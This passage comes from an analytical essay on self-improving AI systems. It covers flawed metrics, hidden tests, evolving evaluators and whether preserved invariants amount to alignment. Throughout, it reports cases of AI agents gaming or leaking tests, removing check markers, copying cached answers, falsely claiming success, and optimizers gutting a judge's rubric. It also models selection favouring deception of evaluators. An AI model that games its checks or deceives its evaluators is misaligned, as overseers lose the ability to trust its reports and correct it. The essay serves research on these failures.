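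A wrong answer key can also destroy an ability directly. Because of an error, Wahi's data pipeline labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly objected to the omission, but the loop counted the objection as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score.

### Hidden tests and longer re-evaluation

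Hiding a test makes it harder to game but does not reliably prevent gaming. Zhang and colleagues report, without giving rates, that the DGM's agents gamed the tool-use check more often when they could see the checking functions. However, the agent that removed the markers had no access to those functions, and GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about tests it was not supposed to see.

Held-out tests can also show when progress is real. The best agent from the DGM's main SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run, while the original agent scored 14.2 percent. But a second benchmark may have the same gaps as the first. An agent that learned to skip certificate checks could do well on both if neither tested security.

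The size of a held-out set limits how much it can reveal. Wahi divided the largest set of cases into 81 for training and 19 for testing. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the test cases, which Wahi considers unlikely to be a coincidence. But the gain on the test cases amounts to only two cases, and repeating an evaluation could change a result by one case. The other held-out sets contained only four to eight cases.

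Wahi also recommends canary cases, which are test cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a contract case whose faulty answer key required the agent to flag a full stop as a serious violation. The agents that copied the cached answers passed it, which exposed them. A perfect score on a test set with a canary therefore suggests that answers have leaked. The method could miss an agent that copies only some of the answers, or one that recognises the canary and fails it on purpose.

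To catch the decline in their example, Moser and colleagues propose keeping the short time limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally re-evaluating the system with a longer one. A longer test after the third update would show that the system solves three tasks, down from six. The loop could then return to the starting version if it had kept a copy. But the longer test would miss the same decline beyond its own limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast a system could decline if its proposals adapted to the schedule of re-evaluations.

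Developers also have to be careful how they respond to the cheating they find. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected it. It credited OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. A self-improvement loop carries the same risk. If an alarm lowers a version's score, the alarm becomes part of the metric, and the loop may favour versions that avoid setting it off over versions that behave better.

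### Fixed checks and learned judges

Adding detail to the instructions of an easily fooled judge may not make its ratings more accurate. Wahi tested this with a language model that rated the quality of 54 code directories from 1 to 5. In the first round, its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 46.3 percent of the directories. The next four rounds tightened the definitions, capped the scores for certain serious defects and added verification steps, but agreement never rose above its starting level and ended at 42.6 percent. In the sixth round, the scoring criteria stayed the same, but the judge had to write its reasons before its score instead of after it, and agreement rose to 51.9 percent.

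Wahi concludes that structural constraints work better than advice, but the evidence is thin. The percentages correspond to 25 exact matches at the start, 23 in the fifth round and 28 in the sixth. A gain of three directories over the original judge could easily be chance. Human engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39, so the experiment partly measured one model's agreement with another.

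Wahi's main proposal is that a learned judge should advise but be unable to overrule a rejection by deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules in code. The checks limit the number of edits and examples in each proposal, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output still has the required format. Over about fifty iterations, the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 proposals by Wahi's count. Six were reversed after the measured pass rate fell, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Wahi did not run a comparison without the safeguards, so their overall effect is unknown.

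Deterministic code can be gamed too, and it contributed to one of Wahi's failures. An optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the program that read them filled in a 3 every time. Because human ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop accepted the change. Wahi includes this case among the 13 that the safeguards caught, but writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The DGM's marker check and the verifiers that agents exploited in the Infinity Machine were also deterministic.

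Deterministic checks are useful because an agent cannot pass them with confident wording, and a person can read the code, find a gap and close it. Wahi also describes such checks as impossible for an optimizer to learn, which seems too strong, because the system returns the exact reason for each rejection and lets the optimizer try again up to three times. Some qualities have no mechanical test. One judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly flagged an illegal three-year contract term. Wahi lists no deterministic remedy for judges that misrank defects in this way.

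### Limiting optimisation

Another remedy is to optimise the metric less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the metric further does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

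Suppose the true quality of a loop's proposals follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one proposal in a thousand triggers a bug that adds a random bonus of between 50 and 1,000 points to its score. If the loop chooses the highest-scoring of 10 proposals, the bug rarely matters, and the winner is on average about 7.6 points better than a typical proposal. If it chooses the highest-scoring of 10,000, about ten of them trigger the bug, and the one with the largest bonus usually wins. That proposal is on average hardly better than a typical one, so the larger search gives a worse result.

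*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses such results to argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write down the true goal mathematically, so they cannot measure how far the metric departs from it or predict when further optimisation will become harmful. The paper suggests stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimise past a certain point.

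They also consider the strong form a plausible default, because a metric for something as complex as human preferences leaves many things unmeasured, and errors can grow in any of them. This is harder to establish, because the proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, and if nobody knows how the errors are distributed, the harmless case remains possible too. The paper also doesn't explain how to choose the limit. Without knowing where the breaking point is, nobody can be sure that a given limit comes before it, though a lower one is more likely to.

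An unpredictable breaking point may still show up in later measurements. Wahi's system issues a warning when the training score rises and the held-out score does not, and a loop could stop at that point. The warning catches only losses that the held-out tests measure.

How much improvement is lost by stopping early depends on the quality of the metric. In 252 AppSci-Bench builds, Srivastava and colleagues found no detectable difference between models that optimised their agents against self-written tests and models that did not, so stopping early would have lost little. The DGM's 80 iterations produced an agent that did about twice as well as the original on an unseen benchmark, and some of that gain would have been given up by stopping early.

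## What stays fixed when the metric has to improve

Stopping early limits the damage a flawed metric can do but doesn't fix it. Developers might prefer to improve the metric along with the system, since a system may outgrow a fixed metric or find ways to exploit it. But a metric that changes with the system may lose the independence that made it useful.

### Outgrowing a fixed benchmark

A benchmark can rank two agents only through tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. As a loop improves its agents, more of the tasks are solved by every agent, so the scores provide less information about which agent is better. Meanwhile, abilities the benchmark doesn't cover may decline. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) traces this pattern through a growing body of research.

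In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the tasks harder over time but did not change how solutions were checked. Their agents write proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. An agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools and proof search method. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, runs Lean and ignores the agent's own reports of success. It also rejects proofs containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

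The benchmark has 76 tasks on three levels, from one-step lemmas to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. After each generation, fixed rules determine how it changes:

1. If the best agent solved no more than 30 percent of the tasks, the benchmark stays as it is.
2. Otherwise, the program retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved.
3. It replaces each retired task with a new one. The new task comes from the next level up if the best agent solves at least 70 percent of the current level, and from the same level if not.
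4. The best agent then attempts the new benchmark, which gives a conversion factor between old and new scores.

For example, if the best agent solves 40 percent of the old benchmark and 32 percent of the new one, the program multiplies scores on the new one by 1.25. This assumes the new tasks are harder for every agent to the same degree. An agent that is good at the topics where the best agent is weak would get too high a score, and such errors can build up over many updates.

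Li and colleagues compared agents on 244 problems that played no part in selection. The original agent solved 12.7 percent of them, and the best agent from the run with the changing benchmark solved 45.1 percent. The two highest-scoring agents from a run with a fixed benchmark solved 32.0 and 26.6 percent. The researchers' explanation is that once agents could reliably solve some of the fixed tasks, selection mainly favoured edits that preserved those solutions.

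The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation because there was only one run of each kind, and the researchers tested nine agents from the changing-benchmark run but only two from the fixed-benchmark run. Progress was also uneven. An agent from the second generation solved 38.9 percent, more than either fixed-benchmark agent, when the benchmark was only about 11 percent harder than at the start. An agent from the ninth generation solved 11.9 percent, less than the original agent. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from a lucky early edit. The study does show that a benchmark can change a great deal without the agent gaining any influence over what counts as a correct proof.

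### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Lean can stay the same because the rules of proof don't change as agents get better at proving things. Research papers have no comparable checker, so a loop that writes them may need a learned reviewer. A reviewer good enough for early drafts may be too lenient for later ones, so *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the reviewers evolve too.

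Each version in the machine's archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that evaluate the results, and a meta-agent that edits the code of both. The search runs in periods called epochs.

1. At the start of an epoch, the machine freezes one evaluator, which grades all the task agents until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers to that evaluator. The machine tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of held-out examples with answers from outside the search. The anchor for paper reviewers consists of real accept and reject decisions, and the one for proof graders consists of marks that people gave to Olympiad proofs.
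3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the frozen evaluator if it does better on the anchor. In a tie, the old evaluator stays.
4. After a replacement, the machine erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps scores from other sources, such as software tests.

Step 3 compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on each evaluator's right and wrong answers. An evaluator that gets 75 of 100 examples right, with an estimate of about 0.67, would beat one that gets 8 of 10 right, with an estimate of about 0.53. Luck can still decide the result when many challengers compete on the same anchor.

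Old scores have to be erased because a lenient reviewer's scores are not comparable with a strict one's. If the old reviewer accepted nine of one writer's ten papers and the new reviewer accepts five of another's ten, the first writer may look better only because its reviewer was easier to please. In the permission experiments, outdated scores kept unsafe programs in use in the same way. To save resources, the machine rescores old agents only when the search returns to them, and it spaces the replacements increasingly far apart. If each epoch ends after twice as many evaluations as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations has to redo at most 2,000 scores.

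Iacob and colleagues compared the machine with a similar search whose evaluators never changed:

| Measure | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks | 75.0% solved | 82.1% solved |
| Polyglot | 69.9% solved | 71.7% solved |
| Generated papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Mean grade for Olympiad proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33, with about four times as much search |

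These figures come from one run per method on each task, and no person judged the papers or proofs. One of the four reviewers and one of the three proof graders came from the machine itself. Without its own grader on the panel, the machine's prover did no better than an existing hand-designed system, with mean grades of 4.03 and 4.08. Another experiment, with five runs per method, changed the task instead of the evaluator. Agents designed rewards for training a four-legged robot to walk, and a growing obstacle made the task harder. The average score on a different task, jumping, was 0.365, compared with 0.306 when the walking task stayed the same.

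Better reviews probably didn't produce the gain on DeepSWE either. The machine replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and the reviewers' scores on the anchor rose. But every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all the code it saw, passing or failing, and the machine had produced its best programmer after only three replacements, so the reviewers' verdicts can hardly have guided the search towards that programmer. Shared code is a more likely cause, since 83 percent of the accepted edits either changed code that the reviewer also used or changed both roles. Luck is another possibility. The last reviewer did distinguish better from worse code. Among changes that earlier reviewers had also judged, it accepted 19 percent of those that failed the tests and 47 percent of those that passed, while its predecessors had accepted 85 and 89 percent. Reviewers can therefore score better on the anchor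 without usefully judging what the system currently produces.

The machine can also add a goal that the anchor doesn't contain. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To counter this, the machine collected papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of the human papers and 29 to 31 percent of the machine-written ones. Iacob and colleagues call this reviewer equally stringent on both, but equal acceptance rates imply equal standards only if the two sets of papers are equally good. A reviewer could also earn the reward by recognising machine-written text, whatever its quality. The people who added this goal had decided that the earlier acceptances were mistakes, which the anchor doesn't establish.

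The anchors stay fixed, as does the program that runs the search, replaces evaluators and records scores. This limits how far the evaluators can improve. With exact scores on an anchor of 100 equally weighted examples, an evaluator that gets 60 right can have at most 40 successors, because each has to get at least one more right. Once an evaluator gets all 100 right, no challenger can replace it, even one that would better judge work the anchor doesn't cover.

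### Losing contact with the outside

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to turn its agents' failures into proposed changes. In *HYPERAGENTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put that procedure in the agent's own code, where the agent can rewrite it. Some of these hyperagents wrote programs to track their scores and kept notes on which changes had worked.

These skills carried over to new work. After practising on paper review and robot rewards, hyperagents had 50 iterations to produce agents that grade Olympiad solutions. The best of these agents reached a median accuracy of 63 percent over five runs, while the original hyperagent's agents scored 0. Transferring only the part that makes improvements gave 62 percent. The gap overstates the gain in grading skill, because the original agent scored 0 for failing to produce answers in the required format.

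In the main experiments, hyperagents could not change how the system evaluated them or chose parents, which is partly why their notes were useful. In one run, after an edit to the paper reviewer, it accepted 94 percent of papers and its accuracy fell from 61 to 52 percent. The hyperagent noted the overcorrection and tightened the acceptance criteria. If it could also have rewritten the correct answers, the same edit might have looked like progress. Zhang and colleagues consider the fixed evaluation good for stability and safety but also a limit on self-improvement, and would like later systems to change it. The main experiments show how much can change under a fixed metric, but they don't test what happens when the metric changes too. A fixed evaluation can also be wrong, as when hyperagents learned from the poisoned benchmark to skip certificate checks.

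A robotics experiment came closer to such a test by accident. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a series of robot tasks and a library for saving code and notes to reuse. In one run, an agent built its own verifier, a program that judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The verifier then passed 699 later attempts, 91 percent of which had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, while two other runs of the same kind reached 15.5 and 23.6 percent. With only three runs, we can't be certain that the verifier caused the difference. But 16 attempts are too few to justify much trust in a verifier, since even a perfect record would be compatible with an error rate of up to 17 percent. New programs also fail in new ways, which the calibration could not have covered.

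In Wang and colleagues' benchmark for simulated robots, a sealed judge gives the final scores. It runs separately from the agent, tests the finished program from starting positions the agent has never seen, and ignores any success the program reports. Agents still found ways around the seal, such as reading the shapes of objects from data files.

Other studies suggest that the bad verifier was an extreme case of a common problem. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two agents that control robots, Claude Code and Codex, which claimed success in 82.1 and 70.9 percent of the episodes they had failed. In an analysis of 23 tasks, a separate judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. The agents had therefore often received enough evidence to detect their failures. In *ReSkill* (2026), a robot system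 failed to store tools correctly in 26 of 202 late attempts, but 24 of those failures passed its own checks on the individual steps. A loop guided only by those checks would have found almost nothing to fix. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents checked their answers more than 99 percent of the time, yet many wrong answers survived. Requiring a system to verify its work therefore secures little unless the verification is accurate.

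Errors like these can build up when a system learns from its own verdicts. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) models a loop in which a generator produces attempts, a verifier scores them and an updater changes the system in response. The coefficient ρ measures how well the verifier's scores agree with the true score. In the model, updates help on average if the useful signal, which depends on ρ, outweighs the noise in generating and verifying attempts. Chojecki assumes that ρ falls as the system optimises against the verifier.

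Suppose each update adds ρ points of real improvement but loses 0.2 points to noise. If ρ starts at 0.8 and falls by 10 percent after every update, the system improves for 14 updates and then gets worse. After 40 updates, it is slightly worse than when it started. In Chojecki's model, fresh human data, a stronger teacher or a better verifier can restore ρ. If ρ were restored to 0.8 after every ten updates, each set of ten would gain about 3.2 points.

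The decline in ρ is a plausible but unproven assumption, and it may not hold for every verifier. Lean, for example, checks proofs correctly however many an agent submits. Chen and colleagues describe a study of language models that set their own problems, in which training usually collapsed if the system did not control what entered its training data or did not tie its rewards to something real. Such a loop needs new information from outside to the extent that the system can learn to exploit its verifier's errors.

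### The regress of evaluators

Protecting a learned reviewer from tampering doesn't make its judgments correct, as the Infinity Machine's scorers showed. A second reviewer that checks the first would also need to be checked.

Zhang and colleagues face a similar regress with improvement procedures, because a system that improves the improver would need its own improver. They avoid this by letting the hyperagent edit its own procedure. This does not work for evaluators. An improvement procedure that edits itself still has to produce agents that do well on the tests, but no such constraint applies to an evaluator that approves its own successor. A reviewer that accepts everything could approve a successor that does the same, and the two would agree perfectly.

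In these systems, the chain of checks ends in different places. The Red Queen machine's code reviewer is checked against a set of code changes labelled by earlier decisions to accept or reject them. The Lean agents depend on the rules of logic and on the people who chose which theorems to include. Robots can be checked against physical outcomes, though the bad robot verifier was checked against only 16 attempts. Someone or something also has to observe those outcomes. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out that sensors, people and learned detectors can all misjudge an attempt, and that a robot may then learn the error and repeat it on real hardware.

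The last standard can also become less reliable if the loop uses it too often. Each time the Red Queen machine selects an evaluator by its score on the anchor examples, it favours evaluators that suit those particular examples. Iacob and colleagues therefore keep a further set of test data out of the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a concealed audit tests finished versions and gives no feedback to the updates it assesses. If developers rerun the loop until a version passes the audit, the audit becomes another selection step.

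### Open-ended tasks

Lean is a reliable last standard because it checks only whether a proof is valid. It can't establish that the theorem is interesting or that anyone needed it, so an agent rewarded for every valid proof could keep producing trivial ones. The benchmark avoids this because people have already decided which problems are worth solving.

The judgment is harder to avoid when the task is to write a good paper. Both the Red Queen machine and Hyperagents use the accept and reject decisions of real conferences. These decisions are external and fixed, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that peer review is subjective and has no ground truth. Their test measures whether an agent can predict reviewers' decisions, not whether it writes good reviews. If reviewers tend to undervalue unusual work, an agent has to undervalue it too to get the best possible score.

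*SCOPE* (2026) tries to ground open-ended tasks in documents. One model, the Challenger, reads a document and writes a question about it. A Judge with access to the same document writes the marking criteria. A Solver sees only the question and must search for the information it needs. For example, if the document is an engineer's report on a collapsed bridge, the Judge might require an answer to identify a corroded cable. The Solver can't meet this criterion just by sounding convincing. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to find questions that still expose gaps in its knowledge. The document provides an external check on facts but doesn't settle whether an explanation is clear, fair or useful. The Judge decides how much those qualities count, so someone still has to evaluate the Judge.

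Iacob and colleagues write that a weak or biased anchor in their system lets evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them accurate but limits them to the distinctions it already contains. Any improvement beyond the anchor must come from additional goals, such as the reward for rejecting machine-written papers. A broader standard, such as "experts would value this work after studying it carefully", covers far more but is too slow and expensive to apply to every change.

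None of these systems has a fixed standard that is both broad enough for open-ended work and practical to check automatically. Developers could instead fix a procedure for updating the standard. They could regularly ask people to judge a sample of the system's latest work, add those judgments to the anchor and erase the scores that depended on the old anchor. The new judgments would cover kinds of output that the old anchor missed, and might have exposed the lenient code reviewers sooner. But they would be only as good as people's ability to judge the work, and a system that learned to impress the judges could influence its own standard. The procedure also has to specify who may authorise a new standard, which the system's scores cannot determine.

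## Whether preserved properties amount to alignment with human values

Suppose the gate makes no mistakes, nothing in the loop can alter it, and every version of the system keeps every property its designers chose. Whether the system is aligned with human values then depends on which properties they chose and on what "aligned with human values" means.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. Invariants are tools for the technical part. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve that part first and then encode any values they like, because the method may restrict which values can be encoded. Learning by maximising a reward is structurally similar to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the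 most happiness. Rights fit such a system less well, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do. Invariants have the opposite bias, since they forbid acts as rights do but do not rank the acts they permit.

### Three targets

One possible target for alignment is the designers' intention, which can differ from their literal instructions. Gabriel recalls an agent that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it went in circles collecting points and never finished. Designers also have to state their intention before they see the results. Otherwise, Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, they could describe almost any harmful outcome as "unintended", and misalignment would become an untestable label for failure.

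Another alignment target is acting morally, whatever the designers intend. A debt collector might want an agent that calls people at three in the morning because tired people agree to pay. An agent that does this well is aligned with its designers' intentions but acts immorally.

The last target is serving a society whose members disagree about what is good. Gabriel thinks this is the main challenge for theorists, and that they should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory. A system that imposed the true theory on people who reject it might act well by that theory and still treat them unfairly.

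### Two invariants, perfectly kept

Imagine a town council uses a self-improving system to plan its buses and answer residents' questions. Every version obeys the rule "never deceive the user".

The council then knows that the system's reports are honest, which helps because staff can correct problems they know about. But a system that schedules no buses and answers every question with "I can't help with that" also obeys the rule. Honesty is part of acting well on most moral views, yet the system could truthfully tell a violent man which bus his former wife takes to work. Some people think a lie would be right in that case, so a system that never deceives would sometimes act wrongly by their standards. Under the rule, residents who want to keep the rural routes and those who want to cut them all get honest information, but the rule does not settle their disagreement. Residents may also disagree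 about whether leaving out an important fact counts as deception.

The rule could instead be "total measured welfare may not fall". The council surveys three districts, and each scores 6, for a total of 18. A new timetable would change the scores to 10, 6 and 3. The total would rise to 19, so the gate would accept the timetable.

This rule guarantees that no accepted change lowers the town's total on the survey. It does not ensure that the buses run on time, which is what the council wanted, because gains elsewhere can make up for late buses. It would also block roadworks that lower the scores for six months before a faster line opens. A utilitarian could approve of the new timetable if the survey measures happiness accurately. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would object, as would someone who thinks the third district had a right to its old service. The rule follows the utilitarian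 view, and nothing in it gives the others a reason to accept that view. It also permits everyone to become worse off if the town grows, because an added district can offset lower scores in the others, as when four districts scoring 5 each total 20.

### Why an invariant cannot supply its own target

These gaps suggest a general argument:

1. An invariant preserves what its designers specified.
2. Any practical specification of human values leaves something out.
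3. No test of the system shows which values are right.
4. Preserving invariants therefore cannot establish that a system has the right values, and the designers have to get those from somewhere else.

An invariant can preserve more than its designers wrote down if it refers to something outside itself. The rule "obey the current law" stays the same when parliament amends the law, but what it requires changes. Researchers have also proposed systems that treat human goals as unknown and learn about them from people's behaviour. Designers of such a system would fix how it learns and leave the goals open. This is a good objection to the idea that invariants must freeze particular values, but the designers still have to choose what the rule refers to. For example, a system that obeys the current law will still obey it after a dictator rewrites it.

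An incomplete specification of human values may be harmless when a system does a narrow job, such as sorting invoices. Großmann accepts that designers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But a specification can become incomplete even if neither the system nor anyone's values change. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds to its target. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help could now contribute to a weapon. A self-improving system is also likely to take on work its designers did not have in mind.

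A test can establish that a system matches a standard, but the standard has to come from outside the test. *SAHOO*'s drift index, for example, cannot reveal misalignment that was there from the start. Tests can still reveal a lot about values. They can show that a system treats two applications differently when only the names differ, or that people support a policy because they are wrong about its effects. A system could also study what people choose and infer what they care about. But Gabriel argues that nobody can work out what people ought to do just from what they do or believe, since they could be mistaken. Someone also has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical.

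### Whether a few prohibitions would be enough

The argument still allows a more modest aim. Designers might not need to specify everything people value if a short list of prohibitions, such as "never help anyone make a nerve agent", ruled out the worst outcomes. Gabriel calls a conception of alignment minimalist if it ties AI to some plausible account of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, and maximalist if it aims for the best account.

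The modest aim is easier to agree on, since people who disagree about the good life mostly agree that nobody should poison the water supply. Narrow prohibitions are also easier for a gate to check than broad ideals, and if one turns out to be too strict, the usual result is a lost benefit. Gabriel cautions that a safe and reliable system could still be far from what is best or from what people want. That is a reason to want more than prohibitions, though it doesn't weaken the case for them as a safety measure.

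Großmann raises the more serious difficulty that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. A small hacking group might give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. If an AI system explained the software, interpreted some logs and adapted some existing code, each step might be acceptable on its own, but together they could make the attack possible. A prohibition on "helping with attacks" would cover the combination, but the gate would then have to recognise an attack from its parts, and prohibitions that are easier to check tend to leave more ways around them.

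Großmann also argues that nobody can list all catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes in a complex society can interact in unforeseen ways. So a list of prohibitions can't guarantee safety, but it can still be useful, because people already know about many of the worst hazards and blocking those would prevent a great deal of harm.

### How much communication agreement needs

A mathematical argument also supports short lists. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) introduced a model of alignment as a conversation that ends when the participants agree. The peer-reviewed version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), gives lower bounds on how long the conversation has to be.

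The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty or harmlessness. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is real, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree on an objective when their expected scores for it differ by at most a small amount, ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. If a person expects a planned reply to score 0.80 for harmlessness and the AI system expects 0.74, they don't yet agree for ε = 0.05.

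Nayebi proves that for some objectives and some starting beliefs, any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

The proof otherwise favors the agents by assuming that they are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, receive every message and face no adversary. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable, and that people will have to agree on a small set of values or prioritize among them.

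The formula alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If we take the hidden constant as 1 and use logarithms to base 2, then 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 0.001 require about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. The number of bits doubles when the number of objectives doubles, which is burdensome but hardly prohibitive. It becomes enormous only if there are enormously many objectives, such as one for every possible state of the world, or if the agents include most of humanity and every pair of them has to agree.

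A stronger bound depends on D, the number of possible states:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)).

Here ν is a minimum distance between the agents' starting beliefs. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a situation, D is about a billion. With 5 objectives, 3 agents and a ν of 0.5, the bound is about 24 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. With 100 features, the bound is far more than all the world's computers could store. Shortening the list of values does little to offset this growth, because cutting it from 1,000 values to 5 reduces the bound by a factor of 200, while adding eight yes-or-no features raises D by a factor of 256.

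This bound needs more assumptions. Each bit of a message can change the relative likelihoods of different states by only a limited factor, so no short message can transform anyone's beliefs. The agents must also reach a shared set of starting beliefs by a particular method before they settle the objectives, and their initial knowledge must be structured so that a single chain of states connects any two states. A third bound, for methods that do not drive the agents' beliefs further apart, drops most of these conditions but adds only ν, which is at most 1, to the logarithm in the original formula.

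All these results concern the worst case. Nayebi argues that alignment can only be harder for real agents, whose reasoning is limited and whose communication is noisy. That is right if the objectives and starting beliefs are held fixed. But real people and objectives may be much easier to align than the hardest ones, and two agents who begin with the same beliefs and information need no messages. Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible in the model, and gives an upper limit on the number of messages.

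The model is limited in what it can establish about values. All the agents use the same scoring function for each objective and differ only in their beliefs about the world, so the model does not directly represent a dispute about whether equality matters more than growth. The agents could also agree and be wrong, for example by all settling on an expected score of 0.9 for a harmful action. The results are best read as a reason to keep the list of protected values short and to concentrate checks where a mistake would do the most damage, which Nayebi also recommends. In separate work, Nayebi proposes corrigibility as such a list.

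### When selection raises human utility

Designers could also leave the values unspecified and select the systems that serve people best. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this selection over many generations. Programs design their own successors, and people control only the fitness function, which determines how much computing power each program's descendants receive.

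Fitness does not always rise in this model. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, people have nothing better to select. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only copies with the same fitness. Under these conditions, average fitness approaches f*, the highest value the programs can reach, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

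Locked copies preserve past successes. A lineage of locked copies multiplies by its fitness each generation, so if two lineages start out equal and have fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.0, the fitter one is about 1,470 times as large after 40 generations. Locked copies eventually take over the population, so almost all of it has stopped redesigning itself.

Human utility is a separate quantity from fitness. Let μ(f) be the average utility of programs with fitness f. Harris proves that if μ is bounded and changes continuously with f, expected utility approaches μ(f*), the average utility of programs at maximum fitness. This may be higher or lower than the initial utility. Suppose that fitness depends on how many hours a day people use an assistant, and that use helps them up to two hours and harms them beyond that. Selection first improves their lives and then makes them worse, which is consistent with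 the theorem. Selection for fitness therefore raises utility in the long run only if the fittest programs are better for people than the original ones, which is an extra assumption about the fitness function.

If utility has no lower limit, the outcome can be catastrophic even when almost every program is close to the maximum. Harris considers a utility of log f, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. If even a tiny share of programs have zero fitness, the expected utility of the whole population is also minus infinity. This represents a world in which a single badly misaligned system is enough for disaster. Convergence does not prevent that disaster, because it makes bad programs rare without eliminating them.

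If fitness has no upper limit, bad programs can remain common. In one of Harris's constructions, each new leading program is so much fitter than all earlier programs that its offspring make up nearly the whole next generation. If 10 percent of those offspring are locked copies, 1 percent are the next leader and the rest are failures, about 89 percent of the population has zero fitness. Average fitness still grows without limit, so someone who watched only the average would miss the failures.

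### Why rewarding apparent usefulness also selects deception

Harris also considers the case where people judge programs partly by how useful they seem. A program's fitness is then the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. Harris proves that, under the earlier conditions, selection drives both parts to their maximum.

Suppose capability can add up to 8 units to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. A program reaches the maximum fitness of 11 only if it has the most of both. An honest program with full capability has a fitness of 8, so the deceptive lineage grows 1.375 times as fast. If the two lineages start at the same size, the deceptive one is more than 500 times as large after 20 generations. The honest programs already have full capability, so they cannot catch up by becoming more capable.

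The result assumes that deceptive programs are no better or worse than honest ones at designing capable successors, and that deception has no drawbacks for the programs that use it. If deception used up effort that a program needed for its work, or if evaluators often caught it and withdrew resources, selection could favour honesty. Harris also leaves out communication between programs, strategic behaviour and any way for people or programs to adapt to each other.

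An invariant against deception would solve the problem if the gate could detect all deception. Suppose it catches only the more obvious kinds, so that undetected deception still adds 1 unit of fitness. The best deceptive programs then have a fitness of 9, compared with 8 for the honest ones, and they still take over, though more slowly. Even with the rule in force, the population would end up consisting of programs whose deception the gate can't detect.

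Harris suggests basing fitness on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. Programs could still exploit flaws in the measure, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. This seems sensible for tasks such as proving theorems. It is much less helpful for moral or social alignment, because no one has an objective test for those, and excluding human judgment from the selection removes the only source of information about what people value.

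### Fair principles under disagreement

Gabriel's proposal to look for fair principles is attractive because people often accept a procedure even when they dislike its result, as most losing voters do after an election. In the bus example, the council could drop the welfare rule and let residents choose the principles for changing the timetable. The invariant would then be that the system may not alter those principles without the residents' approval. A gate can check for that approval much more easily than it can check whether a timetable is just.

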